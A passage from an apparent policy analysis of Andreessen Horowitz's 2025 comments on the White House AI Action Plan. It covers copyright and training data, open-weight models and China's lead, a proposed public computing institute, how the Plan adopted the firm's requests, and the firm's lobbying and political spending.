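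The Justice Department's brief addresses only the training stage and takes no position on pirated sources. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a trade group for rights holders, told Stein in an October brief that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. If Stein agrees, Alsup's distinction between acquiring books and training on them may not hold in New York. That distinction would help startups because buying a million second-hand books at $10 each costs $10 million, far less than a billion-dollar settlement, and requires no negotiation with the authors.

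Rights holders would rather have developers negotiate with them. More than 400 entertainers, including Cate Blanchett and Paul McCartney, sent the White House an open letter against weakening copyright. They named OpenAI and Google, but not a16z, and accused them of wanting to "remove all legal protections and existing guardrails" on the use of copyrighted content. That overstates what either company requested. OpenAI wanted to preserve its models' ability to learn from copyrighted material, and Google wanted exceptions for fair use and for text and data mining. The letter's figures of 2.3 million jobs and $229 billion in annual wages cover the whole entertainment industry and are not estimates of its losses from AI.

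The entertainers' better argument is that AI companies can negotiate licences, as other industries do. The Copyright Alliance adds that a robust market in licences for AI training already exists, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could pay. a16z told the White House that an "aggressive" reading of copyright law would put American developers at a disadvantage to countries with looser rules, such as China. That may well be true, but any cost that a Chinese competitor avoids, including wages and electricity, has the same effect. Somebody has to bear the cost of staying ahead, but a16z's argument does not show that it should be authors.

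The Justice Department's argument about domestic competition is stronger, and it best fits a16z's concern for startups. If training required licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them. How much this matters depends on the form of the licence. Finding and bargaining with a million copyright owners would be a fixed cost that could ruin a startup, but a collective licence priced as a share of revenue would cost it very little. In its March 2026 recommendations, the White House suggested that Congress consider enabling collective licensing, without deciding when developers need a licence.

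### The case for open models

a16z's summary supports open-source models because they reduce "barriers to entry" and provide transparency. Most of these are strictly open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run but may keep the training data and code to themselves. The fullest version of the firm's argument is in a separate paper from April 2026, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*.

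The case for open models is most convincing on cost. A startup that downloads a model does not have to train one, can adapt it freely, and can keep its customers' data on its own machines. Ramaswamy and Perault cite an estimate that switching from closed to open models would have cut average prices by over 70% in 2025 and saved consumers $25 billion. For a company with five engineers, access to open models probably matters more than the outcome of the copyright cases, because the company can build its product without first copying books to train a model.

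The transparency argument is weaker. Ramaswamy and Perault borrow it from ordinary software, where outsiders can read the code and find flaws, but nobody can read a model's billions of numerical parameters that way. Open weights are still valuable because they let researchers examine and test a model in ways that closed developers do not allow, though researchers may not understand how it works.

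The main objection to open models is that a developer cannot take them back after release. If OpenAI or Anthropic finds that criminals are misusing a hosted model, it can close their accounts or add a safeguard the same day. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model a little further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot see or prevent this. President Biden's order on AI listed the removal of safeguards among the risks of open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Senate that bad actors could adapt such models for biological attacks, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared releasing big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack.

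Ramaswamy and Perault answer with the idea of marginal risk, the danger that openness adds to what closed models already pose. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency in the Commerce Department, applied this test in 2024 and advised the government to monitor open models without restricting them. It based that advice on the evidence then available and left open the possibility of later restrictions. The test will not always support open release. If a closed developer can reliably stop people from using its model to design a pathogen, openly releasing an equally capable model adds nearly all of the risk.

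The firm partly concedes the point in its defence of open developers. Ramaswamy and Perault argue that lawmakers should not make these developers control or trace later uses of their models, because the developers cannot do so. They quote an industry lobbyist's comparison with a paper company, which cannot monitor what its customers write. This is a good reason not to impose such a duty after release, but it is also why critics want the most capable models tested before release, when the developer can still delay it. The firm would prefer to punish whoever misuses the model, which would be too late to prevent a biological attack.

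### China's lead in open models

In March 2025, Ramaswamy and his colleagues presented open models mainly as a way to help startups. By April 2026, Ramaswamy and Perault wrote that China led in open-source AI, even if the best closed systems were American. They reported that 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones, that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads, and that Chinese open models made up as much as 30% of AI use in some weeks of 2025.

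The 30% figure comes from a study by a16z and OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, so it describes that service's customers better than AI use as a whole. Download counts can also exceed the number of users, because one user can download a model many times. Still, the figures all indicate wide adoption. Chinese models have also been hard to dismiss as merely cheap since the release of Kimi K3.

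China's lead in open models strengthens the case for releasing American ones, but only those no more capable than the best Chinese release. If anyone can download a capable Chinese model, keeping a similar American one closed does little to protect the public, and it leaves developers around the world dependent on Chinese technology. An American company that published a much more capable model would add a new danger and also give the model to Chinese competitors.

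Chinese models have also divided the interests of American model developers and startups, which a16z treats as one. Many American startups benefit from Chinese models because they are cheap and good. The White House has considered a ban, which might help American developers but would raise costs for startups that build on Chinese models. Ramaswamy and Perault would rather make American models more attractive through public funding and government purchases, and they urge lawmakers not to ban open-source tools.

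Andreessen Horowitz thinks the United States lags in open models partly because policymakers' scepticism after 2022 made developers afraid to release them. Yet by the firm's own account, the restrictive bills failed and the government decided against limits. A simpler explanation is that the leading American laboratories earn their money by selling access to models, so they have little reason to give the best ones away.

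### A public institute for computing

The third pillar turns from rules to public funding. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois as a precedent for the proposed National AI Competitiveness Institute, and they credit the centre with the first web browser. The first browser came from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. The Illinois centre produced Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular. Marc Andreessen, who later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, was one of Mosaic's two main programmers.

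Mosaic is an example of public investment leading to private wealth, and a personal one for the firm. But its programmers wrote it on ordinary workstations, without needing a supercomputer, while the centre paid their wages. The precedent therefore supports paying talented people to experiment at least as well as it supports buying expensive machines.

Three days after the summary, a16z published the details in a separate paper, *A Policy Blueprint for US Investment in AI Talent and Infrastructure* (Perault, 2025). The paper would place the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards. The institute would offer computing through the cloud, and regional hubs would serve startups far from the usual technology centres. Startups could also get vouchers to spend with commercial cloud companies, in amounts that depended on the startup's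 size. An "Open Data Commons" would collect public data, and federally funded researchers would have to publish their data in formats suited to training AI.

The data proposal deserves more attention than it has received, because data that the government already owns or pays for involves few of the copyright disputes described above. This data cannot replace books and newspapers, but it could be particularly useful to startups in medicine or engineering, which might otherwise depend on a specialist publisher, as Ross did.

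Perault does not say what the institute would cost, so it is hard to judge how much it could do. Lending startups enough computing power to train models that rival the best would be very expensive, though a modest programme could help them adapt and test existing models. Startups would also spend many of their vouchers with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which is a drawback for a16z, given its worries about Big Tech. a16z was still proposing the institute in April 2026. By then, New York was developing a shared computing cluster for its research institutions, and California had passed a law to plan a public cloud.

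The training proposals are more conventional. Perault wants technical bootcamps, AI literacy courses for adults, and an update of the 80-year-old National Apprenticeship Act. He notes that 94% of apprentices find employment when they finish, but this figure excludes those who drop out. His most specific idea is a programme to train workers to label data for AI companies, with the companies promising to hire those who become proficient. Labelling is an odd choice for a national programme, because AI can increasingly do the simpler kinds.

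Perault also wants the government to hold prize competitions for AI research and make it easier for startups to sell to federal agencies. Young companies often cannot win contracts without a record of earlier contracts, and may run out of money while they wait for security clearance. These reforms could save the government money and would help startups whether or not a16z had invested in them.

A firm can consistently ask for both lighter rules and public investment. Markets tend to underfund basic research and shared data, and this can be true even if compliance duties do more harm than good. But under the two requests together, taxpayers would share the cost of developing AI while developers would take on few duties in return. Perault accepts conditions on public support for others, suggesting that cloud companies might have to serve startups to take part in major government AI projects.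 The institute could likewise require any startup that trains a powerful model on public computers to test it for dangerous capabilities, using the evaluation tools that a16z wants the institute to provide.

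## How the submission was received and what the Action Plan adopted

The submission attracted little attention of its own. PYMNTS, one of the few outlets to quote it, discussed it in the last paragraphs of an article about OpenAI, Google and Hollywood, and reported only the firm's views on copyright. Public anger over the industry's comments was mostly directed at OpenAI and Google.

Carvão and colleagues read the submission more closely for their Harvard paper. They quote a16z's advice to "prohibit the harms and punish the bad actors" and its complaint about "complex compliance regimes based on the math that an engineer uses". They also contrast its "purely deregulatory framing" with the response from General Catalyst's policy institute, which also wanted public money for infrastructure and training. The contrast is a little unfair, because a16z asks for both in its third pillar.

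### Three other submissions

a16z's main requests were not unusual. On state laws, OpenAI warned of a "patchwork of regulations", and Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) contains an explicit request for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, took nearly the opposite view. According to Carvão and colleagues, it pointed out that state legislatures had begun to grapple with questions of fairness that AI raises.

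The companies differed more over what they would accept in exchange. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government alongside relief from state laws. Google supported model cards and technical reports, which describe how a model works and performs, as long as developers could keep their trade secrets. a16z offered no such disclosure in its summary. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted the public to be able to comment before government agencies adopt AI tools, partly to "weed out bogus products". Public comment would slow the government sales that a16z hoped to speed up for startups.

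The three firms wanted much the same result on copyright. So did AI Progress (2025), a coalition whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The coalition stressed the "essential role" of existing copyright law. a16z differed mainly in wanting the Justice Department to intervene in the lawsuits.

### The requests and the Plan's text

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure and international security. Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser. The table compares the Plan with a16z's six main requests.

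| Issue | a16z's request | The Action Plan's text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal leadership and state laws | The federal government leads on AI models, while states police harmful conduct | Agencies should consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award AI funds. States may still pass "prudent laws". No preemption | Partly adopted |
| Regulating use | Enforce existing laws against harm, without burdensome duties on model development | Agencies should revise or repeal rules that hinder AI. No new general duties on developers, but no commitment to enforce existing law either | Partly adopted |
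| Copyright | Clarify that existing law protects training | Silent | Absent |
| Open-weight models | Continue to support them | The government should create a "supportive environment" for them and help smaller businesses adopt them | Adopted |
| Computing access | A National AI Competitiveness Institute for startups and researchers | A better financial market for computing, and a larger role for an existing research programme. No new institute | Partly adopted |
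| Workforce | AI literacy and training, perhaps including jobs in data labelling | AI skills in education, apprenticeships and retraining. Nothing on labelling | Adopted |

The Action Plan's provision on state laws is weaker than preemption and less precise than a16z's proposal. It tells agencies to limit discretionary funding if a state's AI rules might make that funding less effective. Every state law stays in force, and officials have to decide which laws are "burdensome" and which are "prudent". a16z's proposal distinguished laws about models from laws about conduct. Under the Plan, a state could lose money over a law on how employers or doctors use AI, which is the kind of law a16z says states should write.

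The Plan appeared three weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, which may explain its cautious wording. President Trump went further at the launch, calling for a single federal standard that would override the states.

The Plan partly adopted a16z's argument on regulating use, but departs from it on enforcement. a16z had proposed enforcing existing law instead of regulating developers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal law on deceptive trade practices. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the Plan has the FTC review its final orders and seek to change or cancel those that would stifle AI innovation.

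The FTC did so in December 2025, when it cancelled its order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. It had accused Rytr of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews. a16z's principle could justify the cancellation, since the customers post the fake reviews. But if the government declines to regulate developers and also narrows the older consumer law, the public gets less protection than a16z promised in its summary.

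### Copyright at the launch

The Plan does not mention copyright, although a16z, OpenAI and Google had all asked for help with it and thousands of individuals had written to object. The President addressed copyright in his speech, saying that an AI programme could not succeed if developers had to pay for every book or article a model learned from. He called such payments "not doable" and argued that a person who reads a book and learns from it does not violate copyright.

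The speech came close to what a16z wanted, but it was not the clarification the firm had requested. A speech does not bind the courts or even the Justice Department, and none of the three executive orders Trump signed that day dealt with copyright. The government did not take a formal position until 2026, so "absent" is accurate for the Plan but not for the administration as a whole.

### Open models and computing

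FedScoop (2025) described the Plan's section on open models as a "strong endorsement". Some of the Plan's reasoning matches a16z's. The White House wrote that startups can use open models flexibly without depending on a company that sells access to a closed model. It let developers decide whether to release a model, so it didn't propose the limits that critics of open weights want for the most capable systems.

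The Plan also argues that open models may become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic value". a16z's March summary doesn't make that argument for open models, although the firm made a similar one in 2026. Meta did make it in its response, which, according to Carvão and colleagues, favored government support for exports of open models so that American technical standards would spread. Stanford HAI (2025), a university institute, likewise put "open innovation as a strategic advantage" first among its four priorities. If officials took this argument from a comment, another comment is a more likely source than a16z's.

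The White House accepted a16z's account of the computing problem more readily than its solution. It observed that companies often have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud providers to get large amounts of computing power, and that many startups cannot afford such contracts. It proposed developing spot and forward markets like those for commodities, where buyers could pay for computing as they need it or fix a price in advance. These markets could help a startup that needs a thousand chips for a month, but they would not lower the average price much if chips remained scarce.

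The Plan would provide public support through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing, data and models. It would expand the programme for researchers and educators. a16z had wanted public resources for startups too, so this part of the Plan would help universities more than startups.

The Plan's workforce provisions are the easiest to match to the submission, but they are the least informative about its influence because nearly everyone who wrote about jobs wanted more training. The Plan's more distinctive workforce proposals concern electricians and other workers who build data centres, and a research hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effects on employment.

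### Testing frontier models and biosecurity

Parts of the Plan reflect a different view of AI from a16z's summary. The White House wrote that the most powerful systems may pose "novel national security risks in the near future", including help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. It assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models for these risks. It also called for research into interpretability and control because "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". This description, like Rampell's "black boxes", does not fit the firm's comparison of AI with computers.

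These measures still do not regulate development. The centre is to test models "in partnership with" their developers, and the Plan does not require a company to submit a model or delay its release if the results are bad. a16z could accept the measures without giving up its second pillar, and its later roadmap proposed similar federal testing.

The biosecurity section is stricter, but its requirements apply to research institutions and DNA suppliers. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on promises. Screening is a sensible defence because someone who gets a recipe for a pathogen from a chatbot still has to obtain the material. It also applies before anyone has committed a crime, so the White House accepted for DNA suppliers the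 kind of preventive rule that a16z had resisted for model developers.

### Whether industry wrote the Plan

Critics quickly accused the government of letting companies write its policy. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, a report from an association of privacy professionals, quotes opponents: "We can't let Big Tech and Big Oil lobbyists write the rules". The launch, co-hosted by the All-In podcast, on which Sacks is a regular presenter, did little to calm them. Fortune (2025) credited the Plan to Sacks and to Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former Andreessen Horowitz investor.

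But some people outside industry also praised at least parts of the Plan. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told IAPP that the Plan was "unbalanced", mainly because of its treatment of state laws and its attempt to regulate the truthfulness of AI, but he counted its support for open models, evaluations and security among its strengths. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI's catastrophic risks and had attacked several of the companies' submissions, titled his review "America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good".

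Anthropic, which had pressed for safety measures, said with some justification that many of the Plan's recommendations reflected its own response to the government. It had asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build up its capacity to test models for national security risks, and the Plan assigned that testing to the renamed institute. a16z and Anthropic disagreed about much of AI policy, yet the Plan included things each had asked for, so a match between a request and the Plan is poor evidence that the request influenced it.

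The Harvard study helps to show how common the requests were. Carvão and colleagues read 45 responses by hand and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model to classify the full set. They had first compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the two models' classifications matched about 99% of the time on type of respondent and about 85% of the time on outlook. After discarding 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, they had 16 from Big Tech, 249 from smaller technology companies and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society".

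That last group includes individuals, universities and civil rights groups, but also trade associations, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. The paper's broad finding, that industry wanted speed and uniform national rules while civil society wanted accountability and redress, comes mostly from the responses its authors read by hand. Agreement between two language models doesn't prove that either classified the comments correctly.

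The study labelled each comment with worldviews, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate", but did not count specific requests. Among the 45 responses read closely, it lists at least eight besides a16z's that favoured federal preemption or a single national standard: those from OpenAI, Google, Meta, True Ventures, General Catalyst's institute, the US Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable and the Business Software Alliance. IBM, Meta, Intel and Cloudflare supported open models or open-source software. The working paper appeared in June 2025, a month before the Plan, so it could not test which requests succeeded.

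a16z's less common requests are more useful for tracing influence, because fewer other people could have suggested them. The National AI Competitiveness Institute is not in the Plan, and neither are jobs for data labellers or statements of interest in copyright cases. What the White House adopted was mostly what many others had also requested. This does not prove that officials ignored the submission, since one more voice may have strengthened a popular idea. But there is no sign in the Plan of a proposal that only a16z could have supplied.

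The administration had also chosen its direction before the comments arrived, so it did not need Andreessen Horowitz to persuade it. Trump had ordered the removal of "barriers" to AI in January 2025, and Vice President JD Vance had warned against excessive regulation in Paris in February. Dean Ball, the OSTP adviser who did much of the drafting, had criticised California's proposed AI safety law as a policy researcher in 2024.

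### What public comments can reveal about capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads its regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. One form is information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that only the companies fully understand. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests concerning AI. They excluded comments shorter than two pages and counted the evidence cited in each of the rest.

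Businesses cited less than most other organisations. For comments of the same length, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Businesses also mostly cited websites. About half of their comments cited the company's own work, but other organisations cited their own work at similar rates. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

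That finding is reassuring only about comments. The study did not measure whether officials changed their minds, and a company with other ways to reach them may not bother to make its case in public. Tran and colleagues note that the AI industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, media coverage and congressional testimony. They also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who argues that a rule's alignment with one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. The written record for the Action Plan is especially thin because OSTP did not have to explain which comments it had accepted or why.

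### Access, former staff and money

a16z had much better channels than a 15-page comment. In December 2024, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of corporate influence, Marc Andreessen stated that he was spending about half his time at Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate, helping with appointments and policy. Krishnan then joined the White House, where he worked until June 2026. Scott Kupor, a managing partner at a16z for more than 16 years, became head of the federal personnel office. If a16z influenced the Plan, it may have done so by helping to choose the people in charge before anyone asked for comments. The administration's early agreement with the firm would then be partly a result of its influence.

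In February 2026, eleven months after the submission, Bloomberg Law reported that a16z was "regularly the first outside call" for senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides considering moves that might affect technology companies' AI plans. Bloomberg's *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) cites a former White House official who said that the firm could effectively veto almost any AI proposal. A White House spokesman replied that only the President had a veto, and McCune, the firm's lobbyist, also said that Trump alone made the administration's AI policy.

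The veto claim comes from one unnamed person, and people tend to exaggerate lobbyists' influence. Birnbaum and Seddiq also report that Microsoft and Amazon had signalled to lawmakers that they would compromise on federal AI standards, while a16z rejected proposals that would put significant new duties on developers. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told them he had asked the firm how his AI safety bill should define a small developer. He said a16z suggested any company with up to $50 billion in annual revenue from AI products, which would have exempted practically everyone.

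The firm spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in 2025, twice as much as in 2024, though some of this concerned cryptocurrency and other subjects. Andreessen also donated to support Trump's 2024 campaign. Birnbaum and Seddiq put the amount at $2.5 million, while the Revolving Door Project lists more than $5.3 million to two pro-Trump committees. It also lists $3 million to a third committee in the spring of 2025, while officials were preparing the Plan. Neither source has evidence that the donations bought a particular provision, though the timing will look suspicious to critics.

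The largest political spending came too late to affect the Plan. In August 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that a new political committee, Leading the Future, had gathered $100 million from backers including a16z to defeat candidates who favoured stricter AI regulation. Accounts of the firm's share differ. Birnbaum and Seddiq attribute $50 million to Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz together. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) attributes the same sum to a larger group that includes OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The Revolving Door Project counts $50 million from the firm plus $25 million from Andreessen himself.

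The most direct report of a16z's influence on an official text came from a person close to the White House, who told Birnbaum and Seddiq that the firm had helped draft the executive order on state AI laws that Trump signed in December 2025. The order also echoed a16z's argument that the Constitution limits the states' power to regulate a national AI market. No comparable account has emerged of the firm helping to draft the Action Plan.
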